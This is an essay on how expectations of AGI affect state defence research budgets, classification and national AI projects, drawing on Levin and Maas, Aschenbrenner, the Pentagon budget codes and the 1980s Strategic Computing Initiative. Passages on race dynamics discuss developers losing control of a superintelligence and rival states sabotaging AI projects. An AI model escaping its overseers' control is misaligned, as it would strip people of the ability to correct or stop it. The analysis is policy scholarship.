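# How the prospect of artificial general intelligence shapes state defence research funding and secrecy

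## What is AGI, and how do states fund and conceal defence research?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. A government that expects either one soon has reasons to change what its armed forces pay for and what it lets researchers publish, since a machine that could do the work of scientists, analysts and engineers would be useful to almost every branch of a military. It is hard to establish whether governments have acted on that expectation, because officials talk about AGI, spend money on AI, and restrict what companies may release or export, and any one of these can happen without the others.

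### Definitions, and a loose official vocabulary

The gap between AGI and superintelligence is smaller than their definitions suggest. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, gave two reasons. A human-level machine would keep the advantages computers already have, such as speed and vast memory, so by the time it matched people at everything else, it would already be superhuman at many things. It might also improve its own design, with each version better at producing the next, and quickly become superintelligent. That self-improvement is a projection, but it explains why strategists who write about AGI are rarely thinking of machines that only match humans.

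There is no agreed test for whether an AI performs "as well as humans". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the term AGI "nebulous" and proposes measuring AI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so their totals matter less now than how much their scores varied across abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new things.

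Critics object to this measure for different reasons. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it proves little, and that the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks would be a better measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the narrower objection that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether a system that performs only when prompted would count. This omission is probably the bigger problem for a defence ministry, because buying a system that answers an analyst's questions is very different from buying one that runs an operation unattended.

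A ministry can buy AI without settling these questions about AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the systems they tested had a narrower range of abilities than educated people but were far better at some specific tasks. An armed force that wants one of those tasks done has a reason to pay for such a system.

For that reason, a budget line for "AI" is poor evidence of any belief about AGI, and so is a US budget line for "super intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" but kept the old statutory definition, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. The Department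 of Energy has since announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, including projects on interfacial separations and reasoning about the subsurface.

Even when officials do mean AGI, they sometimes leave it undefined. In Section 1535 of the defence policy act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. The text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), defines artificial intelligence and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. In the same section, Congress also asked for a strategy and a report but set aside no money for building anything.

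### Fission and electricity

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The standard example is nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which is used in both power stations and bombs. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across the whole economy. Armies also depend on electricity, but a government could not have reserved it for them without cutting off power to its own factories.

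AI resembles both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs and could cause harm on a large scale. Critics answer that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has applications across the economy and society. Guards can lock up fissile material and inspectors can count it, but AI is mostly software, and anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. Some of the writers Hatz reviews suggest advanced computer chips as a counterpart to uranium, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers. They concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that the release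 of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is also a lesson. More immediately relevant to funding and secrecy, the two comparisons support opposite policies. Officials who compare AI to electricity will want companies to adopt it quickly and will leave publication unrestricted, while those who compare it to fission will want a protected programme and closed journals. The prospect of AGI strengthens the case for the second policy without making AI any less useful to hospitals and banks, so a state that takes AGI seriously may want both.

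### From basic research to procurement

The United States sorts its defence research money by stage and publishes the sums. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) gives the Pentagon's definition and code for each stage. Basic research (6.1) is study with no specific application in mind. Applied research (6.2) is the search for ways to meet a recognised military need, short of designing a particular system. In advanced technology development (6.3), engineers build components and trial models and test them in the field or in simulation. They then test prototypes under conditions close to real operations (6.4), before doing the engineering and manufacturing work that readies a system for full production (6.5).

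Procurement, the purchase of finished systems in quantity, is outside the research budget. Three further codes do not fit the sequence. Code 6.6 covers laboratories, test ranges and management, 6.7 covers upgrades to systems already in service or cleared for production, and 6.8 covers software pilot programmes, which may use a single account for development, testing and purchasing.

A new method for training neural networks might begin as university mathematics funded under 6.1 and become a tool for sorting satellite images under 6.2 and 6.3. It might then go into a prototype ground station under 6.4 and, years later, reach a regiment through procurement.

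Most of the money goes to the later stages. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2025) lists $2.5 billion for basic research in fiscal 2024, $7.6 billion for applied research, $11.3 billion for advanced technology development, and $39.2 billion for components and prototypes. The Pentagon calls the first three stages its science and technology budget. They made up about 15% of its main research account that year, according to the *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service.

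The early stages are small, but they matter a great deal to universities. Universities received nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money in fiscal 2022, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon provides 46% of federal funding for university computer and information science. Secrecy at these stages would therefore affect researchers who expect to publish.

Commercial AI can bypass this route. A company can train a model with its investors' money, and a ministry can then pay for access to the more or less finished product as it does for other software. Military use of AI can therefore climb steeply while spending under the research codes stays flat. Conversely, a rise in 6.4 spending may come from a missile programme unrelated to computing.

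Another difficulty is that the most quoted figures are often the president's requests, and Congress decides how much to provide. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration requested $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon for fiscal 2027, compared with $1.01 trillion enacted for the year before. The request included $350 billion in "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to provide outside its yearly spending bills. The Senate's defence bill, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary, offers nearly $1.1 trillion in ordinary yearly funds for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together, including some $69 billion that the administration had wanted as mandatory money. The *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology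 and Autonomy". This is the largest technology heading in the mandatory request, but the label doesn't show whether its drafters had AGI in mind.

### What a classified budget hides

Classification hides what defence money is spent on more than how much is spent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How '27 Budget Requests Compare* lists $54.6 billion of programmes marked classified in the Department of the Air Force for 2026, and $74.3 billion in the request for 2027. That is a little under a fifth of the department's money in both years, though some of it may pass through its budget to other bodies. Newsroom America reported that the Pentagon published a total figure of $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026 for the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for the armed forces' own intelligence work.

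The Congressional Research Service counts classified research under 6.7, the budget code for upgrades to existing systems. That code received $50.6 billion in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, more than twice the whole science and technology budget. An outsider cannot tell from the total how much went to upgrades, such as a better radar for an old aircraft, and how much to classified research. Budget requests can show growth in classified research without disclosing its purpose. The Space Force's classified research budget, for example, would triple under the 2027 request, as Machi reported in *Fiscal 2027 Request Positions Space Force To Ramp Up R&D Portfolio*.

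Vague wording can conceal nearly as much as classification does. In *The $1 Trillion Black Box*, Coburn and Talbot (2026) found $32.6 billion in a single line of the defence spending law, labelled "Other Procurement, Air Force".

The published totals limit what the Pentagon could be hiding, but the limit is high, and the absence of a public budget line for AGI is weak evidence that no secret programme exists. Levin and Maas thought such a programme could look different from the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. A state could secretly support private companies, and it could spread the work across many places because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than nuclear physics. They also argued, in 2020, that a secret American or Chinese commitment would at least have started persistent rumours, given how openly AI researchers then worked. That inference is weaker if researchers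 have since become less open.

### Four choices open to a state

Governments led early nuclear work, whereas private industry dominates AI, a contrast Hatz finds throughout the literature. The frontier labs, which build the most capable models of their time, are companies that employ the researchers and hold the model weights. A state that wants or fears what they have has four choices.

A defence ministry can buy an AI system from a company. This gets it a working system quickly, but the company still decides what to build next and who else may have it.

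A state can subsidise a company through research grants, cheap power and land, or guaranteed orders. The state pays the company to work faster or in a direction it favours, but leaves the company in control.

A state can restrict who may obtain the technology or learn how it works. An American framework of June 2026 tends toward restriction, though developers join it voluntarily. The National Security Agency, the country's signals intelligence service, judges new models under the framework against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

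A state can also build its own AGI. A state AGI project is a programme in which a government funds and directs the building of AGI, whether in its own laboratories or through companies. If the government only provided funding, the programme would be a subsidy. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science that President Trump launched in 2025, resembles a state AGI project in some ways. The executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) reprints, opens with a race for "global technology dominance". But applying AI to science does not by itself amount to setting out to build AGI.

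States can combine these choices, as the wartime atomic project did with building and restriction. Each leaves a different trace in the public record. Purchases appear in operating and procurement accounts, subsidies in the research codes or a civilian ministry's budget, and a state project in very large capital sums unless the government classifies them. Restriction costs almost nothing, so a government alarmed by AGI might restrict a great deal without spending more than before. A government that thought AGI was a fantasy might still spend money on chatbots for all its clerks.

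### Means of secrecy

A government that chooses to restrict information about AI has five main means:

- Classification limits information that the government controls to people with a security clearance. It normally reaches a company's work only where the company works for the state.
- Export control requires a licence to pass goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners.
- A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application.
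- Prepublication review is a government check of research before it appears, which authors may accept voluntarily or owe under a contract.
- An informal request has no legal force. An official asks a lab or a journal to hold something back, and the lab may comply because it needs that official's goodwill elsewhere.

Frontier labs do much of their work with private money and without a government contract, so ordinary classification does not cover a good deal of it. The labs also keep secrets for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has withheld a paper to hinder a competitor or because an agency asked it to.

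Three questions about governments follow. Does the prospect of AGI increase funding beyond what ordinary, useful AI would have attracted anyway? Do announcements of progress lead states to get involved, and if so, do they buy the technology, fund its development, censor the research or build rival systems? And what should we expect, given the history of earlier dual-use technologies, especially nuclear fission?

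## Why would the prospect of AGI change what a state spends on research?

A government will pay for useful AI whether or not AGI is coming. It will spend far more because of AGI only if its officials believe that the money would bring AGI sooner and that it matters a great deal which country develops it first. In 2020, Levin and Maas tried to work out when officials could reasonably start to hold the first belief.

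### Surface area and the runway

Extra money doesn't speed up every kind of research. Levin and Maas point out that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists understood the theory well enough to divide the work into parts, such as enriching uranium and working the metal, and give each part to a separate team.

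Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how readily researchers can divide a problem and work on the pieces at the same time. A problem with a small surface area requires a series of insights that each depend on the one before, so hiring a thousand more scientists barely speeds up the work. When the surface area is large, a rich government can make faster progress by hiring more researchers.

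The term "runway" refers to the stage at which researchers understand AGI well enough that very large funding would bring it within a few years. "A few years" loosely means somewhere between the three and a half years of the Manhattan Project and the eight of the Apollo programme. A "sprint" is a project that takes advantage of the runway, using roughly ten to a hundred times the resources of existing AI projects.

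There may never be a runway, meaning a period when a large budget would help, because AGI might depend on a single discovery that would then let researchers build it cheaply on machines they already had. Levin and Maas thought this unlikely, because the atomic bomb, the moon landings, the sequencing of the human genome and the detection of gravitational waves all took large-scale engineering. But they chose their examples from famous large projects, which excludes any cheap breakthrough by one person, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

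The 2020 paper "Roadmap to a Roadmap" describes a possible "runway" to AGI, a stage of research at which a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten the time needed to build it. The paper judged that a runway most likely existed but was still some way off. It also allowed that AI researchers might already be on it, if existing methods needed only more data and computing power.

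### From no to yes

In Levin and Maas's account, state spending would rise suddenly rather than gradually. They imagine governments repeatedly asking whether any amount of spending would get them to AGI quickly. While the answer is no, a modest budget makes sense, and states give up little by cooperating internationally, because breaking away would gain them only things like better tools for cyberwarfare. Once the answer is yes, a state that broke away could have a decisive advantage over its rivals within a few years. Its incentives can change this way even if its intentions do not, so years of restraint are poor evidence that the restraint will last.

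Officials who conclude that their state could build AGI through a crash programme will assume that the other side could too. Levin and Maas treat this as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A government might start a programme before it was sure that one could succeed, to avoid coming second. The pressure would apply even to states that had never wanted AGI for attack or domination.

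The argument depends on what officials believe, so it also applies when they are wrong. They can misjudge the science. Levin and Maas, for example, count the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 as a premature sprint. Officials can also misjudge a rival. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American one, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, when his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

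A state could easily make a similar mistake about AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that outsiders can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, even though many Americans talk as if the race had begun.

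### The six signs in late 2026

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that the runway was near, and conceded that they were rough.

The first is a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if researchers solved them all. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes something close to this. In its account, competitors rely on known mathematics and model designs, refine their models and compete for chips. If continuing this work were enough to reach AGI, that would be a roadmap. But the field has no agreed list of what is missing. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test come closest, but a low score on one of them identifies a gap, not a way to fill it.

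Another sign is a known relation between what goes into AI research and what comes out, which economists would call a production function. Companies have had a partial one for years in scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve as developers add data and computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cautions that researchers still don't understand well how computing power turns into performance, and that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers. A finance ministry could estimate how many chips $100 billion would buy much more easily than how many years sooner those chips would bring AGI.

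The third sign, capital intensity, is the clearest. Progress is capital-intensive if it depends more on things money can reliably buy, such as hardware, than on rare scientific talent. In 2020 Levin and Maas noted that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3, the most startling AI system of that year, had cost an estimated $12 million, less than the missiles and pilot's helmet for one fully loaded F-35 fighter. Chessen and Martell wrote in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that training one model might cost as much as $100 billion by 2027. Even if that figure proves much too high, frontier AI now depends on data centres and power stations.

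Levin and Maas also looked for parallelism, meaning several promising ways round each obstacle. This is probably the weakest of the six today. Chessen and Martell complain that private money heavily favours the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. They want the government to pay for alternatives, partly in case China succeeds with one. Having several rich labs helps less if they all pursue the same design, because the same obstacle could stop them all.

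Fast feedback, the fifth sign, lets a sprinting state use money to save time, because researchers can try something, see the result and try again. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, which ought to shorten the cycle. But the largest training runs are still slow to prepare. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that developers run smaller experiments before a big run, and suggest that this is part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected.

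The last sign is how insiders behave. If a lab suddenly attracts vastly more funding, it has probably found a way to use it. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and the largest deal they mentioned was Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, spread over several years. They took this as evidence against a runway, reasoning that Silicon Valley would surely have invested more if AGI were within reach.

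That observation is now badly out of date. Leading AI labs raise and spend tens of billions of dollars a year, which by Levin and Maas's own reasoning is evidence for the opposite conclusion. It is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020, however, because investors can now expect to profit from AI systems that fall well short of AGI.

Governments can also reveal their intentions by becoming nationalistic about AI or by putting large sums into opaque partnerships with companies. American officials have adopted the language of a sprint. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). President Trump's order for the Genesis Mission compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, a comparison that a South China Morning Post commentary called "compelling, but also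 misleading". But officials can say such things without spending anything, and Levin and Maas were asking about policy and money.

Of the six factors, capital intensity and private funding have moved furthest towards a runway since 2020. There is still no agreed list of sub-problems, and without one a government would struggle to know what a sprint should fund beyond more chips.

### What 0.4% of GDP would buy

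Levin and Maas used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme to estimate what an all-out effort to build AGI might cost. They estimated that each project took about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, a share equal to about $80 billion a year in 2020. Other large scientific projects cost far less. The Large Hadron Collider, Europe's particle accelerator, cost about $475 million a year to build, and ITER, an international fusion reactor, just under $2 billion a year. Levin and Maas attribute the difference to strategic urgency, since the engineering was arguably of comparable difficulty.

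Berg and Ho put 0.4% of GDP at about $122 billion in 2025, which implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion. Each additional trillion dollars of GDP adds only $4 billion, so growth since then has made little difference. The share is less certain. Berg and Ho give 0.8% for the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion today, apparently because they count all of NASA's spending.

Private companies can now afford a sprint, which Levin and Maas thought would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". In February 2026, Alphabet, which owns the frontier lab Google DeepMind, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, and Amazon told its investors to expect about $200 billion. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and much of the rest pays for serving customers rather than for research. Still, each company planned to spend more in a year than the Manhattan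 Project's share of GDP would amount to today.

As a result, the two measures that Levin and Maas used for a sprint now give very different figures. In 2020, $80 billion was both 0.4% of GDP and far more than ten times what any AI lab had. A government that wanted to spend ten times what Alphabet plans to spend would need about $1.8 trillion, or nearly 6% of GDP. That would be a wartime budget, larger than what the administration requested for the whole Pentagon for fiscal 2027.

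Berg and Ho estimated how much computation a national project with Apollo-scale funding could use to train a model. They assumed that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, and that each year's chips give 30% more computation per dollar than the last. The project then runs all of its chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. Allowing for a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Spending the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP instead would give half as much.

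Berg and Ho made a second estimate by adding up the AI chips that American companies were already on course to own. These would be equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100s, then a standard AI chip, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their final estimate was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run when they wrote. They estimated that a national project would reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend.

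Electricity would be a smaller obstacle than chips. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The government could put its own orders first under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence.

The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and a single operator in control of the chips. It also assumes that Nvidia can keep supplying them, which a war over Taiwan might prevent, and that such large orders would not raise prices. A model trained with 10,000 times the computation would not be 10,000 times as capable. Berg and Ho did not recommend or predict such a project. Their date of 2027 no longer applies, because the three years of spending would have had to begin in about 2025, but a later project might bring a similar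 acceleration.

Berg and Ho found that American companies would spend roughly $244 billion a year on AI hardware even without a national project, if Nvidia's sales kept growing as they had. Much of what a national project would add comes from putting the country's chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, which is worth about a year of progress even if the government does nothing else.

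A state could get much of the benefit of a sprint to AGI without a large research budget by deciding who may use the chips that companies have already bought. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow this. Read literally, the Act means the president could compel companies to accept contracts and could control the supply of scarce materials and services, leaving too little computing power for anyone else to train a frontier model. Whether a president could do so in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

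### Calls for a state AGI project

The best-known forecast of a state AGI project came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called this a prediction rather than a wish, but he also argued that no other arrangement was sane, and gave four grounds:

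- Private labs cannot protect their work from China's intelligence services, which could steal the weights of a superintelligence outright.
- A superintelligence would be a source of military power, and the head of a company should not command it.
- Competing start-ups would take risks with safety. Somebody has to be able to delay a training run for three months when the tests look ambiguous, even if a rival is catching up.
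- The United States will need a clear lead over authoritarian states, and the means to stop others from building superintelligence for themselves.

His argument about security has some independent support. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, which found that labs may need government help to stop determined states from stealing model weights. But such help is much less than a takeover, and a government could guard the labs' data centres while leaving them in private hands.

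Aschenbrenner expected something short of literal nationalisation. He thought the labs might "voluntarily" merge, or that the Pentagon might deal with them much as it deals with Boeing. He expected the change to come late and all at once, as it did with Covid in March 2020, when Congress went from inattention to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. This is close to Levin and Maas's flip from no to yes, except that he expected governments to be moved by fear rather than a technical roadmap, after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a lab.

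In November 2024 the first recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) said that such ideas had not yet influenced policy much. The dominant view in Washington was that the US should keep a general technological lead over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence.

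In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, called for several parallel AGI "moonshots" in a memo to the president titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The group argued that the country could afford several because AGI depends on more than hardware, and that this would make success with one of them more likely. It also proposed an AI cluster on a military base near Washington under a general's command, and wanted the National Security Council to prepare options for disrupting hostile AGI systems abroad.

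Its main reason was that China was better organised. It counted at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aimed at AGI, and none in the United States. Yet the group also reported that private AI investment in 2023 was almost nine times as large in the United States as in China. It was describing a lack of state direction rather than money. The same is true of Aschenbrenner, who expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars but did not list a lack of money among his reasons for a government project.

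### Whether AGI is one thing that a state can own

Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also want a national programme. They think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model because it had a single product, and they expect the country that uses AGI most widely to gain the most. They prefer Apollo, which civilians ran in public.

Their programme would pay for AI education, research into safety and security, new kinds of data and much more electricity. Secrecy would hinder most of this. They fear secrecy would increase public distrust of AI, and they expect it to fail anyway because knowledge of transformers has spread around the world since 2017.

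Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which followed once the state had dealt with the military ones. Boeing built bombers for the air force before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. The example helps his argument less than it seems to, because an airliner and a bomber are separate products, while a company that sells access to a general AI model sells much the same thing to a hospital as to an army. A state that reserved the most capable models for defence would therefore also be withholding them from civilians.

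States don't usually need to own an industry to keep a military secret. Private companies make steel, jet engines and computers, and states classify the particular bomber or missile that contains them. If AGI is an input of this kind, a defence ministry can buy it and protect only what it adds, such as its own data, tools and plans. Taking over the AI companies would then be unnecessary as well as expensive. That arrangement would fail if a model could design weapons or break into a rival's networks with little or no adaptation, and Aschenbrenner's confidence that the state must step in depends on AGI being able to do so.

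Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are closer to Aschenbrenner on this point, although they oppose a race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They have seen no credible account of how light regulation of private labs could last, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. But a government can get more involved without building AGI itself.

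### Alarming a rival

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence, though they accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that other states understand this. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat their nuclear deterrents. But a state that expected to lose its deterrent would have strong reason to interfere before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres.

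They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, but its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off attacking because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning, which implies a very close race with no time for safety.

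Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the work has a stronger motive to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that developers would be most likely to lose control of a system during a sudden leap in its abilities. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few officials or executives enough power to overthrow American democracy.

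For these reasons they reject the prisoner's dilemma and describe a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 2, and the state it leaves behind scores 0. Each does best to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would do best by racing alone. They therefore disagree with Levin and Maas about how much a state would gain by winning, which would be little if winning brought a high risk of war, a machine nobody controls or a coup at home.

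Trust is hard to establish, and Katzke and Futerman give an example of how it could fail. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10% would reverse their decision, provided that each side could verify the other's compliance.

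Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the fact that frontier labs train their most advanced models on the same sorts of chips they use to serve customers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

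Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as carrying a high risk of war, of losing control and of a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate the risk that terrorists or other malicious users would obtain the technology as low, because a single project could limit its spread. Under light regulation, they rate the risk of losing control as equally high, the risk of misuse as much higher and the risk of war as moderate. These are the judgements of two researchers who favour a worldwide halt, but they suggest that a central project would give a state more protection against theft and misuse while frightening other governments.

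Rendall and colleagues are less sure that fear would lead to war. They argue that most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither China nor the United States is likely to attack a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a rival whose AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. If they are right, war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest, but the other two dangers, losing control and a coup, are unchanged.

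### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rivals could also damage a project without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers may soon deter one another in this way. It calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States can already sabotage a threatening AI project, for example with cyberattacks, and a state that knows this may decide against starting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks, but describing existing incentives and suggesting how to keep them stable.

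If they are right, a sprint is a poor investment, since a rival could ruin it for a fraction of the cost. But Barnett and Scher point out that security at AGI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to see how far the work had got and interfere with it. That may be possible while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but Barnett and Scher think this could change. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a determined state. A government that feared sabotage might increase its spending to pay for guards, duplicate data centres and counter-espionage.

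### The Manhattan Project as a model

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has become so common in Washington that it may itself be influencing policy. Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks it helps in one respect, by drawing attention to how much power rests with single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic make the consequential decisions about releasing their models. But she stresses that AI models cause harm differently from nuclear weapons, which kill directly and have never been released for general use. The harm from a model comes later, when some of the people with access to it misuse it.

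Aschenbrenner starts from the same worry about individuals and concludes that the government should take charge. Gibbons's comparison is a reason to hesitate, because government control of nuclear weapons leaves sole authority over them with the president. Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this objection by proposing that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the most important difference between the Manhattan Project and today's AI race is who pays. He says private wealth, risky bonds and improvised finance drive the AI race, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that halted the frontier labs, or took them over on terms their investors disliked, might well cause one. This gives officials who are worried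 about AGI a financial reason to leave the labs in private hands.

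## What happened when the Pentagon last funded machine intelligence on a large scale?

Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. This goal was close to what is now called AGI. Congress approved the money two years after Japan announced a similar project. Four years after that approval, the programme's managers were cutting its AI research.

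### Easy money, then cuts

ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research (DARPA since 1972), paid for much of American AI in the 1960s. Most of its computing money went to a few universities, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which had to give almost no account of how they spent it. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, quote the AI pioneer Allen Newell on his ARPA grants: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

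Support then shrank in stages. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government on machine translation, reported that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and federal agencies withdrew most of their funding for the work. The Mansfield Amendment of 1970 barred the Pentagon from research with no direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had not lived up to its promises, and the research council that had commissioned his report then limited its support for AI to a few universities.

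George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wanted milestones and military applications. He complained that AI researchers expected "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon", and he drastically cut funding for speech research when it missed its targets. The share of the DARPA computing office's money that went to basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% by fiscal 1980.

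### The Japan card

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, and work began the next year. The machines would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, raised the loudest American alarm about Japan. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in AI. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing", and suggested that DARPA, which had long funded his own work, was one of the bodies that could respond. Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, thought DARPA was too relaxed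 about Japan. When it asked for $50 million to start a programme of its own, he urged it to spend "substantially" more.

The DARPA officials who wanted this money, director Robert Cooper and computing office head Robert Kahn, went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the Japanese threat to argue for the funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later said, and he admitted that he had made the trip to collect material for the argument.

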